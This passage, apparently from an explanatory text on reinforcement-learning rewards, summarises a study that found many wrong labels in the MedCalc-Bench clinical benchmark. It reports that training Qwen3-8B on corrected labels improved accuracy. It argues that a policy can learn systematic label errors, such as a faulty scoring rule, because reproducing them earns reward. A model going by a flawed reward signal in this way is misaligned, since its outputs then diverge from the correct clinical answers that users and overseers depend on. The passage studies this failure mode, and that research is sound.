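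MedCalc-Bench is a collection of about 11,000 such problems. To produce its labels, GPT-4 extracted the facts from patient notes and scripts calculated the scores. In *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues checked these labels with two independent language model pipelines and sent the most disputed cases to physicians. They flagged more than a quarter of the test labels as probably wrong. Some errors came from misread notes and others from faulty calculation rules. Some questions had no valid answer because the record lacked the necessary information. In a blinded sample, physicians agreed with the corrected labels more often than with the originals.

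Ye and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO twice, changing only the labels that determined the reward. The policy trained on corrected labels was 8.7 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on uncorrected labels, measured against labels aligned with physicians' judgments. They had thought it plausible that the errors would cancel out during training, as random errors might.

If a quarter of the training labels were also wrong and the policy rarely reproduced a wrong label, the original reward had an FNR of about 0.25, an FPR near zero and a J of about 0.75. Such a reward should mainly slow learning if the errors were random, but a policy can learn errors that follow a pattern. A faulty calculation rule, unlike a misread note that affects one patient, gives the wrong total for many patients with the same type of score, and a policy that adopts the rule earns the reward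 each time.
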